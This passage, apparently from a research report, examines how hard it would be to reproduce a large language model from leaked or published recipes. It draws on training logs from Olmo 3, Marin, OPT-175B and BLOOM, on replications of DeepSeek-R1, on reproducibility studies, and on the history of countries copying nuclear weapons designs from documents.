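Retuning a mixture takes little compute. The Olmo 3 team trained about five models per category, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens. For 24 topics, that takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. But the method involves hidden choices. Chen and colleagues found that papers on earlier methods rarely explained how many small models to train, and that none of the six methods they compared limited how often a text could repeat. A rival with the Olmix code could copy their solutions to both problems. Some numbers in recipes reflect no expertise.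 Marin's engineers say they set the extra weight for their high-quality sources "more or less arbitrarily".

### Tokens and document boundaries

Marin tested three tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and chose Llama 3's. The engineers compared loss per byte of text because longer tokens give the model more to predict at each step, which makes the loss per token look worse. A specification would normally name the tokeniser but might not mention the conversion to loss per byte, which a rival would need to compare loss curves across tokenisers.

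Chat models use special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. The Olmo 3 team added some chat examples to the later part of pretraining and tested versions with and without these tokens. With them, the model's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell from 49.4 to 0, because the model had begun to write the tokens into its answers and the scoring program could not read those answers. When ordinary text replaced the special tokens, the score was 46.0. The team chose to separate messages with blank lines and leave the special tokens for the fine-tuning stage. The 0 was mostly a scoring failure, not a loss of mathematical ability, but a rival who saw it in the middle of a run could easily conclude that the run had failed.

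Next, software packs the tokens into sequences of a fixed length, often 4,096 tokens. One sequence may hold the end of a cooking recipe and the beginning of a court ruling. Developers have to decide whether the model can use the recipe's text when it predicts the ruling, and allowing this produces no error message. SmolLM3's team blocked it because doing so made training on long texts faster and more stable.

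Boundaries also misled Marin's engineers when they checked the 8-billion-parameter model. When they trained it for longer periods at a low learning rate, its loss fell on most test texts but rose on others, including tweets and forum posts. Some of those test texts ended with a space, while the training texts did not. At the lower learning rate, the model learned to give that final space an even lower probability, so the higher loss did not mean that it had become worse at informal English.

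### Marin's faulty shuffle

Training software should draw text in random order, so that every batch is a fair sample of the whole. Storing a random order for a huge data set takes a lot of memory. Marin's software calculated the position of each draw instead:

position of draw x = the remainder when (a × x + b) is divided by N

The formula (a × i + b) mod N gives the block of text to use at draw i, counting from 0, where N is the number of blocks and a and b are fixed whole numbers. If a and N have no common factor greater than 1, N draws reach every block exactly once, but the order can be far from random. For example, if N is 1,000, a is 3 and b is 0, the first 334 draws are blocks 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 999, which is a straight pass through the data. If the first half of the data holds forum posts and the second half legal texts, the model trains on 167 blocks of forum posts and then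 167 blocks of legal text.

Near step 190,000 of the 32-billion-parameter run, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on separate validation text did not change. A damaged model would have done worse on both, so the engineers concluded that the training text had changed, although they had not touched the mixture. They had already begun to suspect the shuffle. They replaced its formula with a Feistel network, which splits the binary digits of each position into halves and scrambles them over several rounds. Like the old formula, the network reaches every block exactly once and needs no stored list, but it mixes much better.

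The team discarded the whole final stage and repeated it from step 160,000. This wasted 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as went into the finished model and far more than the loss spikes had wasted. The second attempt scored 42.7% on a coding benchmark, up from 29.3%, and 69.1% on GSM8K, up from 54.7%. But the team had also replaced the contaminated maths data and added more Python code, so the scores don't measure the effect of the new shuffle alone.

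In a written summary, the team would report that it shuffled the data, which was true before and after the repair. A competent engineer who knew what to look for could find the weakness in the code's shuffling formula in minutes. The engineers who wrote it had little reason to look, because their software always drew a fixed share from each data set, and this had kept earlier weak shuffles from causing visible trouble.

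### Resuming a run in the right place

A checkpoint has to restore more than the model. If the optimizer's averages are missing, Adam starts again from a single gradient g. After its usual correction for the first steps, the update is

learning rate × g / √(g²) = ± learning rate

When a run resumes without its running averages of the gradients, every parameter at first moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is mostly noise. Normally a parameter with a noisy gradient moves much less, because positive and negative gradients cancel in the running average. The resumed run therefore needs a new warm-up. Marin used a warm-up of 1,000 steps when it restarted its 32-billion-parameter model with a changed attention layer.

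Marin clipped unusually large updates by comparing each update with the previous 128, so when the engineers rebuilt the optimizer's state, they also had to restore that history. A rival could not learn this from a specification that listed only the clipping threshold. One person held most such knowledge about the run. According to the Google Open Source Blog, a single researcher kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other projects. Much of that knowledge is now in the public retrospective.

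The data loader must also resume at the right place. Marin changed its batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 at step 18,500, when it lost some of its chips, and back again at step 21,010. A loader that calculated its place by multiplying the step number by the current batch size would have repeated about 9.5 million sequences at the first change and skipped about 10.8 million, or 44 billion tokens, at the second. Neither error would do much harm in a run of 6.4 trillion tokens. Returning to the start of the data after every failure would be much worse, since the model would see the early text repeatedly and might never reach the rest. The loss could also look better than it should, because the model would have seen the text before.

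### Replacing a missing corpus

Data is arguably the hardest part of a recipe to transfer. A thief may get the code but not the text, because the text is so large. SmolLM3's training set took up 24 terabytes, thousands of times more than a code repository. A rival can crawl public websites again, though some will have changed or blocked crawlers. It cannot crawl licensed archives, private conversations with users, or answers that a company paid experts to write.

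Some steps of the pipeline use other AI models. The Olmo 3 team used two versions of Google's Gemma 3 to remove private information from PDFs, and OpenAI models to write some of the synthetic text. A rival can download Gemma, but OpenAI could withdraw its models at any time, and a different model would write different text even with the same instructions.

The Olmo 3 team tested how well such replacements work. It wanted to use three published data sets, but at least one had restrictive licence terms, so it made its own versions by following the published methods. It then measured how many points a partly trained model gained from a short period of training on each.

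| Published data set | Olmo 3's version | Benchmark | Gain from the original | Gain from the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwallowMath | CraneMath | MATH (competition problems) | 16.0 | 18.5 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | MegaMatt | MATH (competition problems) | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| SwallowCode | CraneCode | HumanEval (coding) | 10.3 | 5.0 |

The maths versions matched the originals, although the amounts of text were not always equal. The coding version gave half the gain with 5 billion tokens and 13.5 points with 12.5 billion. So a skilled team with a written method but not the original data came close in two cases and needed more text in the third. All three datasets were rewrites of public text, the easiest kind to replace.

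A rival that trains on different text also can't compare its loss curve directly with the original, which would be the best check on its run. After Marin's 8-billion-parameter model moved to a new corpus, its loss on one test set settled considerably lower. The engineers thought this might be only because the new corpus and the test set were formatted similarly.

A rival can now start from public data, including the Olmo 3 mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, and from public tools for deduplication, filtering and removing benchmark questions. The most direct evidence that one open corpus can replace another comes from Marin, whose engineers switched corpora partway through training. They blended the old corpus, DCLM, with Nvidia's Nemotron-CC for 2,000 steps and then continued on a mixture built around Nemotron-CC. They expected a large spike in the loss, but it jumped only briefly and then settled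 slightly below its earlier level. The finished model averaged 66.6% over 19 benchmarks, against 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, though both had probably seen some of the questions.

At 32 billion parameters, Olmo 3 is close to Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose training data is not public. Olmo 3 scored higher on short written answers (79.8 to 68.5) but lower on maths (61.9 to 64.7), code (39.7 to 48.3) and multiple-choice science questions (74.5 to 82.2). The two models differ in more than their data, so the gaps are only a rough guide to what a rival would lose by relying on open text.

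## Attempts to rebuild models from published recipes

Several teams have tried to rebuild a famous model from the paper that described it. These attempts resemble a small leak, because a paper holds much less than a thief could copy from a company's servers. Having less information made the work harder for these teams than it would be for the rival imagined in this report, but they were often more experienced, which made it easier.

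The best-documented case began with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the code or the weights. The paper gave the size of every layer, the optimizer's settings, the learning rate and the proportions of the text mixture. This was nearly a full specification, but the paper did not describe failed runs and identified two of the five text sources only as Books1 and Books2.

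### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta set out in 2021 to match GPT-3 and to publish everything about the work, including a 114-page logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes the resulting nine models, the largest of which, OPT-175B, is the same size as GPT-3. According to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), unofficial notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, the work started with five engineers who had about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption, which left about two months for everything else.

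They used much of that time on runs that they later abandoned.

| Run | What the engineers tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings from Meta's earlier language models | Disappointing results |
| 2 | Ten times more weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step | The loss stopped falling |
| 3 | Values closer to GPT-3's for gradient clipping and the optimizer | They found a bug in the code that splits the model across chips |
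| 4–10 | A repair of the bug, several reversals of earlier changes, a doubled batch | No clear improvement |
| 11 | Their best guesses, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 | Instability within a few hundred steps, then ten relaunches |
| 12 | Settings as close to GPT-3's as possible | The run finished, after more than 50 relaunches |

For run 12, Meta's team clipped gradients at 1.0, set weight decay to 0.1, and set β₂, the decay rate of Adam's running average of squared gradients, to 0.95. OpenAI had published all three values in its 2020 GPT-3 paper. The engineers knew that paper well, but Meta's own settings differed from those published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and they had no good way to tell which were best. They trusted their own laboratory's settings first and took more than a month to switch to the published ones.

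Meta's team departed from the GPT-3 paper by setting a peak learning rate of 0.00012, twice GPT-3's. Late in the run, after repeated divergences, they cut the rate to 0.00006 to match GPT-3, and later went as low as 0.00003. Starting at GPT-3's rate might have saved some trouble, but it wouldn't have been enough, because the run became unstable at that rate too. Meta also trained on different text, so nobody can say what rate GPT-3 would have needed on Meta's data.

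Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months of training on 992 chips, and the engineers replaced more than 100 servers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

The divergences were harder to deal with. The run used FP16, and when the loss diverged, the loss scale tended to collapse while the values in the model's last layer grew. The engineers used these signs to choose a checkpoint to return to. They picked one where the loss scale was still at least 1 and from which the last layer's values would shrink rather than grow, then resumed with a lower learning rate. Early in training they had also cut the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped.

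Another precaution concerned how gradients were averaged. Adding the gradients of 992 chips and then dividing by 992 can exceed FP16's range, while dividing each one by 992 first can round small gradients to zero. The software therefore divided by roughly 32, the square root of 992, both before and after the addition, and anyone who copied the code would get this precaution automatically.

Zhang and colleagues write that they tried plain gradient descent in place of Adam, found that progress soon stalled, and switched back. The experiment showed very little about whether plain gradient descent works at this scale, but someone who read only the paper would conclude that it doesn't. The run records include problems that the paper leaves out. The engineers first tried to imitate plain gradient descent by changing Adam's settings, but one of the changes never took effect, which made six relaunches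 worthless. They then ran plain gradient descent itself once, with a bug that turned off weight decay and a learning rate that was probably too low.

The records also show a data fault that a falling loss can hide. An early version of the text contained extra escape characters (backslashes that software inserts before certain symbols), and the model lowered its loss by learning to predict them. The team corrected the text before run 11.

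Teague said that a 66-billion-parameter model the team trained alongside the 175-billion one was even less stable, so scale wasn't the only source of trouble. Zhang also told the audience that the team had overlooked BF16 as an alternative to FP16. They were using Nvidia's new A100 chips, which had different best settings from the previous generation, the V100.

The copy, OPT-175B, scored nearly as well as GPT-3. Without examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of 16 standard language tasks and fell behind on three. With examples, it did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on average. On one reading test, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even by querying GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service, so their test procedure must have differed from OpenAI's. A rival without the original test code would face the same problem, and might think its model had fallen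 short when only the scoring differed.

By the definition used here, OPT-175B was an eventual success rather than a first-attempt success. Working from a paper without help from its authors, the team succeeded within three months, but it restarted from zero about ten times, and the final run took about twice the planned 33 days.

Meta's team also could not have written down all the reasons for its final recipe. Teague reports that the engineers settled most questions by argument, without a formal process of experiments. Zhang and colleagues explain that testing each mid-run change separately would have needed drastically more compute. They point to the code as "the final source of truth" for details that the paper omits, including any they may not have noticed.

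### BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trials

BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers led by Hugging Face, had similar problems at the same time. It was building a large multilingual model, so it did not copy GPT-3's data, but its design was GPT-like and its early trials used GPT-3's learning rate of 0.00006. These trials, at 104 billion parameters on V100 chips, kept failing. In the twelfth experiment in *tr8-104B-logs*, a public folder of BigScience's training records, halving the learning rate helped until the loss spiked at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. Other spikes ended the runs they occurred in.

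The finished model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, and the group trained it on 384 A100 chips in BF16. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes the earlier divergences to FP16's narrow range and reports that BF16, with FP32 for the most sensitive operations, solved the problem. This explanation is plausible, but the group presents it as a hypothesis, and the chips and the model's shape had also changed. *104B Training*, BigScience's description of the trials, shows that the failed model was extremely wide for its depth, with 16,384 values per token and a width-to-layers ratio of 512, against a usual 150 to 200. BLOOM has 14,336 values per token and 70 layers, a ratio of about 205. A rival who read *BLOOM* would learn to use BF16, a sensible default, but might not learn to avoid very wide models.

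The description of the trials begins with a warning that much of it is out of date, because the instabilities kept forcing changes, and it refers readers to the launch script for the current setup. A thief who took only the written documents from a project like this could therefore end up with the settings of a failed run. The launch script and the dated chronicle would correct that. According to the description, the group also adopted a more numerically stable form of attention because Corby Rosset, a Microsoft researcher, suggested it. After that, the change was a few lines of code that anyone could copy.

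### Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, examined GPT-3 and eight similar models to find out what had slowed their spread. He counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture as the original and scored within 2% of it. By his account, Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. The only other explicit attempt he knew of, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, ended with a 20-billion-parameter model.

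Those 23 months say little about how hard the recipe was to follow, because most of them passed before Meta began. Cottier's estimates for the two projects are these:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

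The ranges around these figures are wide. Cottier gives $5 million to $33 million for GPT-3's final run. Most of the saving came from better chips, and the totals that include experiments are based on the assumption that such projects use about three times the compute of the final run. The table therefore can't show whether OpenAI's paper spared Meta any experiments. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ablations, smaller comparison models and downtime roughly doubled OPT's carbon footprint. The team sizes don't match Teague's five engineers because Cottier counted contributors from the author list.

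DeepMind was much faster than Meta. It had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, without trying to copy GPT-3. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google had been held back by not realizing that scaling up language models was worthwhile, since both already had the engineers, data and computers. A short announcement gave such companies most of the useful information. Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up the spread of similar models.

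For everyone else, he ranks access to compute as the main obstacle. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of his study, ranks expertise second, specifically the ability to overcome the difficulties of training large models. He did not find data or algorithmic ideas to be significant bottlenecks, because data cost far less than compute and most of the ideas were public.

Cottier also tried to estimate how far compute can substitute for expertise. To replicate GPT-3 by 2022, a group with about $2 million for all of its compute would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had, because it could not afford failed runs. With $10 million, it could have managed with about four people who had two years' experience between them of training models with at least a billion parameters. On his figures, a rival with plenty of chips could make up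 for inexperience by running more failed attempts, as Meta's engineers did on a smaller scale. The estimates come from a simple model with several inputs based on intuition, and he was 70% confident in its broad implications.

Even so, two person-years is some experience with large models. The rival's engineers have never worked on the stolen recipe, but some of them would probably need to have trained a comparable model. Such engineers were rare in 2022 and are surely more common now.

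### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built from its V3 model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published the weights and a paper describing the method, but not the training code or data. DeepSeek reported that one version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with simple programs checking whether its final answers were right.

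Four days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported using the same approach to teach models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters to search for solutions and check their own work on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of compute. Within days, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology got similar results with a 7-billion-parameter model and 8,000 school competition math problems. The core idea was evidently simple enough to convey in a paper.

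Reaching DeepSeek's actual results was harder. In the same month, Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to rebuild what DeepSeek had left out. Hugging Face listed the missing pieces as how DeepSeek had put together the reasoning data, which settings worked and how they changed with model size, and how compute and data traded off. The project's first step was distillation, which meant collecting answers from R1 itself and training smaller models on them. This step doesn't test the recipe, because it needs only the finished model. By late May the project had completed it and published 350,000 checked examples.

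The most informative attempt came from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, who published a method called DAPO in March 2025. They said that missing details in the reports on leading reasoning models had kept others from reproducing those models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had also used, and measured progress on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47%, but the researchers got about 30% with a plain implementation of GRPO, the learning method named in DeepSeek's paper.

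Four fixes and a filter for overlong answers raised that to 50%, in half the training steps that DeepSeek had used. The largest gain, about eight points, came from discarding certain problems. GRPO has the model write several answers to a problem and scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward) / spread of the rewards

When the model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the average, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens more often as the model improves, so less of each batch contributes to training. DAPO keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full of problems with both right and wrong answers. Its other fixes changed how far one update could raise the probability of an unlikely token, gave every token the same weight regardless of answer length, and softened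 the penalty for answers that ran out of space.

DeepSeek may well have solved these problems in code that it kept private. If so, one paper's omissions roughly account for the 17-point gap between 30% and 47% that a capable team faced before it did its own research. The team needed about two months to close that gap. None of these groups repeated the reinforcement learning on a model as large as DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter original, so the reproductions don't show what fails at that size.

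### What controlled studies of papers found

Famous models attract unusual effort, so ordinary papers are a useful comparison. In 2019 the machine learning researcher Edward Raff reported that he had tried over several years to reproduce 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them (63.5%), counting a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims.

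Raff asked the authors for help with 50 of the papers. He reproduced 85% of the papers whose authors replied and 4% of those whose authors didn't. The gap suggests that authors' help matters, but the replies may not account for all of it. Raff wrote mostly when he was stuck, and authors who answer may also write more careful papers. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017 and mostly described algorithms that one person could program, which is much smaller work than a modern training run.

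In 2024, Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials where these existed. They gave up on eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and reproduced 11 of the other 22 fully or in part. The success rate was 86% when the original researchers had shared both code and data, and 33% when they had shared only data. The quality of the code's documentation made no difference as long as the code ran, but poorly described data often prevented reproduction. The sample is small, but the results fit the idea that a repository contains much that a paper leaves out, and that a thief could use it without understanding all of it.

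OpenAI ran another test in 2025, as part of a benchmark built mainly to measure AI agents. For comparison, it had people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning try to reproduce three recent conference papers without the original code. After 48 hours of work, the best of three attempts at each paper earned about 41% of the available marks on average. The participants might have done much better with more time.

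Reinforcement learning has had the most trouble with details missing from papers. In 2018 Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' averages differed so much that they looked like results from different algorithms. A rival team that falls short of a published score after one run can't easily tell whether it made a mistake or had bad luck.

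Logan Engstrom and colleagues studied PPO, a method that many developers later used to train chatbots on human preferences, and from which GRPO descends. The paper that introduced PPO attributed its improvement over an older method, TRPO, to a new way of limiting each update. The published code also rescaled the rewards, used particular starting weights and lowered the learning rate over time, among other small changes that the paper mentioned in passing or not at all. When Engstrom's group tested the parts separately, these small changes accounted for most of the improvement. The code was public, so PPO's inventors had not hidden anything. They had apparently misjudged which part of their work mattered, and if so, a copy of the program would have been more useful than an interview with them.

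### How much of the know-how is secret

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, suggest that experience nobody writes down is not essential, since companies without it should otherwise fall far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Nobody has shown that the open-weight developers have the internal files of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

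In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, guesses that access to one company's private information is worth about as much to him as seeing the semi-public information, including rumours, from two and a half months in the future. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He thinks AI companies have little "secret sauce", partly because open-weight models lag only slightly despite having less compute and worse data. He expects secrets about algorithms and architecture to matter least.

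His estimate covers only what would help him make AI safer, which is less than a rival would need to know to train a model. For his purpose, it hardly matters which learning rate a company uses or how its engineers handle a loss spike. He also hears a good deal from friends in the industry, so he isn't a typical outsider. Some of the secrets in his own examples lasted much longer than two and a half months. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, to itself for about ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text before DeepMind published it in 2022.

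Shlegeris notes that the developers of open-weight models probably relied substantially on distillation, which would make their lag in capabilities smaller than their lag in methods. A developer who trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of its recipe without learning the recipe. A thief with stolen documents could do the same, but any success would then be partly due to the stronger model as well as the documents.

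The larger objection is that the teams following published recipes already had experience with the work. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had trained earlier generations of models before their well-known ones, with many failed experiments along the way, and such companies can hire people who learned the work elsewhere. Meta, for example, had released ordinary language models of up to 13 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 1.1 trillion before OPT, according to Zhang and colleagues. Even with that background and OpenAI's paper, the OPT team needed eleven runs to find settings that let it finish training. A team that had never trained a large model would presumably have needed more.

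None of the groups following a published recipe had run records. Meta had OpenAI's final settings but no account of the settings that had failed, and the ByteDance group had DeepSeek's description but not the code. Few such records are public. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists logbooks from only six projects between 2021 and 2023, among them OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, and recommends them as one of the best sources on unstable training. Outsiders could fairly test a complete leak by retraining one of these models from its code, data and logbook alone. Nobody appears to have done this at the size of OPT-175B, probably because better designs had made it a waste of money by the time the records were published.

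A model rebuilt from a published recipe would match the original only approximately unless the data came with the code. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) advises engineers who want to repeat a run exactly to keep the same code version, tokeniser, list of data files and weight for each source. It warns that even collecting the same web pages a second time is enough to prevent an exact match.

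### Linwei Ding's files from Google

Few public cases involve someone taking AI documents outright. According to American prosecutors, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and improving Google's technology. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

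The files mostly described the design of Google's AI chips, the machines that contain them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one task, rather than a recipe for a particular model. Like ByteDance's and Meta's recovery software, the files are hard to use without the systems around them. Much of Google's software is written for chips that Google does not sell, so Ding's company would have had to build the chips or rewrite the software.

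No working system based on the files is known. That is weak evidence that they were useless, because he had little time to use them. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, within about a year of the company's founding, and prosecutors charged him that March. He had also worked on Google's systems since 2019, so even if his company had succeeded, that would not have shown that the documents were enough without an engineer who knew the systems.

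## Copying nuclear weapons from documents

No company is publicly known to have trained a model from a rival's stolen files, but several countries have tried to build nuclear weapons with another country's documents. Historians know roughly which of them had documents, which had people who had done the work before, how long each programme took and whether its first test succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used this history to argue that even a country with detailed documents would have to repeat much of the original work.

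### The case for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if bomb design depends on skills passed from person to person, a country could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. The usual view is that this is impossible because the physics is in libraries all over the world. They answered that libraries hold only part of the knowledge, since a skill disappears when the last people who practise it retire without training successors. After a break of perhaps two generations, engineers would have diagrams, reports and old weapons but no experience of making new ones, so they would have to reinvent the bomb.

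The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once factories had produced the plutonium. The laboratory's first staffing plan, from late 1942, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but practical problems that the physicists had expected to be minor also needed large teams. In July 1944 the laboratory abandoned one of its planned weapons because plutonium from the production reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had studied first.

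Los Alamos is weak evidence about copying, since it had nothing to copy. Much of what it lacked in 1943 may have been ordinary engineering knowledge that somebody could later write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this is possible, although they think the historical record is evidence against it.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories bear more directly on written knowledge. The interviews avoided classified matters. By then designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, which contained everything the laboratories had managed to put into equations. The designers still described the programs as approximations that they had to correct against nuclear tests. They regarded a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured yield was within 25% of it.

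Designers called their sense of when to trust the programs "judgment." A newcomer with the right physics training needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. Another tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because "It's too dynamic." Some of this judgment was collective, since younger designers took their results to senior ones for review. Factories also reported parts with small scratches, and designers decided which scratches mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon.

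Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing and cited judgment as the reason tests were needed, so they had a motive to stress it. But laboratory members who favoured a ban gave the same account, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that simpler designs are more forgiving. A country that copies an old, simple weapon may therefore need much less judgment.

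### The Soviet Union and Britain

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, received the papers in the second half of 1945. He and a few trusted colleagues were already working on their own design, but they decided that copying the American one was safer. Nobody who had worked on the American project joined the Soviet one. The Soviet team successfully tested its copy in August 1949.

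The Soviet scientists took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton first asked for 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up with many times that number. He later wrote that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. But the scientists had reason to check even complete and correct information, because Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who oversaw the project, suspected that the intelligence might be a deception. The repeated work therefore does not prove that the papers were inadequate.

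The papers let Soviet scientists concentrate on one design, whereas the Americans had pursued several in parallel. The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which would mean the intelligence saved two or three years. The country still had to build reactors and processing plants to produce plutonium, and it did not have enough for a bomb until 1949.

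More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, but they had to leave their written records behind, and a 1946 American law ended further help. They compiled a working manual from memory. The most useful contributor was Fuchs, who had smuggled out papers and remembered the work unusually well because he had been reporting on it to Moscow. The group could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not taken part in every kind of work at Los Alamos, and there were some practical methods that none of them knew.

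The British had hoped the manual would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but it did not. An early plan had put the staff of the whole atomic research establishment, including its reactors, at under 400. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The bomb project began in 1947, and its first weapon was tested in October 1952. The weapon worked, but it was not a copy, because the project's leader, William Penney, had changed the design in 1950 and his team changed it again in 1951. Penney made the 1950 change because he worried about an accident when the crew completed the bomb in flight.

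Britain, which had experienced people, took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had papers from spies. The comparison is unfair to Britain because Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while British ministries resisted releasing skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium.

France and China are useful comparisons because they had less help. Both countries' first tests succeeded. French scientists had worked on producing materials for the wartime project, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that France copied anyone's weapon. The French government committed to building a bomb in the mid-1950s and tested one in February 1960. China's programme took about nine years, from 1955 to 1964. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype, then withdrew the offer. Two Soviet weapons designers sent to help left behind shredded but legible papers when they went home.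 Their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

### Livermore's first two tests

The United States founded Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Livermore staff with the right clearances could read all of Los Alamos's diagrams and data, and Los Alamos also provided some technical help. Only a few of the Livermore staff had designed nuclear weapons before. The core of the group was about forty people from the University of California, including around twenty physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Bad feeling between the laboratories limited how much their staff worked together in person.

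Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the supporting tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955 and began to earn trust as a weapons designer only in 1956.

Dennis argues that missing tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but seldom stops it, and uses Livermore as a leading example. Livermore's first two devices failed even though its staff were competent, the documents were complete and it was in the same country as Los Alamos. But Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos, whose documents described a different kind of weapon. Its devices used a novel material in the hope of making bombs smaller, and nobody knew from experience whether they would work. The failures therefore show the danger of departing from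 a recipe more clearly than the danger of following one without the people who wrote it.

### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

Pakistan may have received more help than any other country. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a 1966 test. Dennis cites news reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two weapons. For the separate task of enriching uranium, Pakistan had both documents and the metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a European enrichment company before he came home.

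Pakistan still took several years to master the design. One American official remarked that a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis concludes that the gift had little effect on the speed of the programme. That is hard to verify, because Pakistan did not test until 1998, largely for political reasons, and the date of its first usable weapon is uncertain. Outsiders have not been able to fully check the reports about the uranium. If they are true, Pakistan had both the design and the material, and its slow progress would be the best evidence that know-how was missing.

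Libya made the least use of what it bought, although it bought the most. Khan, who by then was selling nuclear technology abroad, apparently promised it a complete system, from enrichment to machining the finished material. Libya gave up the programme in 2003, before it had a working plant. Its officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had received weapon design documents but that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate them. Dennis points out that Libya also bought advanced conventional weapons that its forces could not operate. He expects that such a country would have depended on its supplier for every skill, and that a dishonest supplier could have sold it faulty equipment without being caught. Libya lacked general engineers, though, so its failure shows little about a recipient that has them.

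Iraq is a better test of whether competent engineers can build a bomb without experience. Its programme ran from about the mid-1970s until the 1991 Gulf War and had generous funding and a fairly large technical workforce. Its staff searched the literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought much of their specialised equipment from Western companies. Inspectors later found at least five designs, each better than the last, but none was finished. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that the programme's main weakness was a shortage of skilled personnel.

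Other obstacles held Iraq back. Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which left the harder route of enriching uranium, and Iraq chose an old, slow method of enrichment. Dennis notes that Western intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq because they expected it to start where earlier programmes had finished.

### Fogbank

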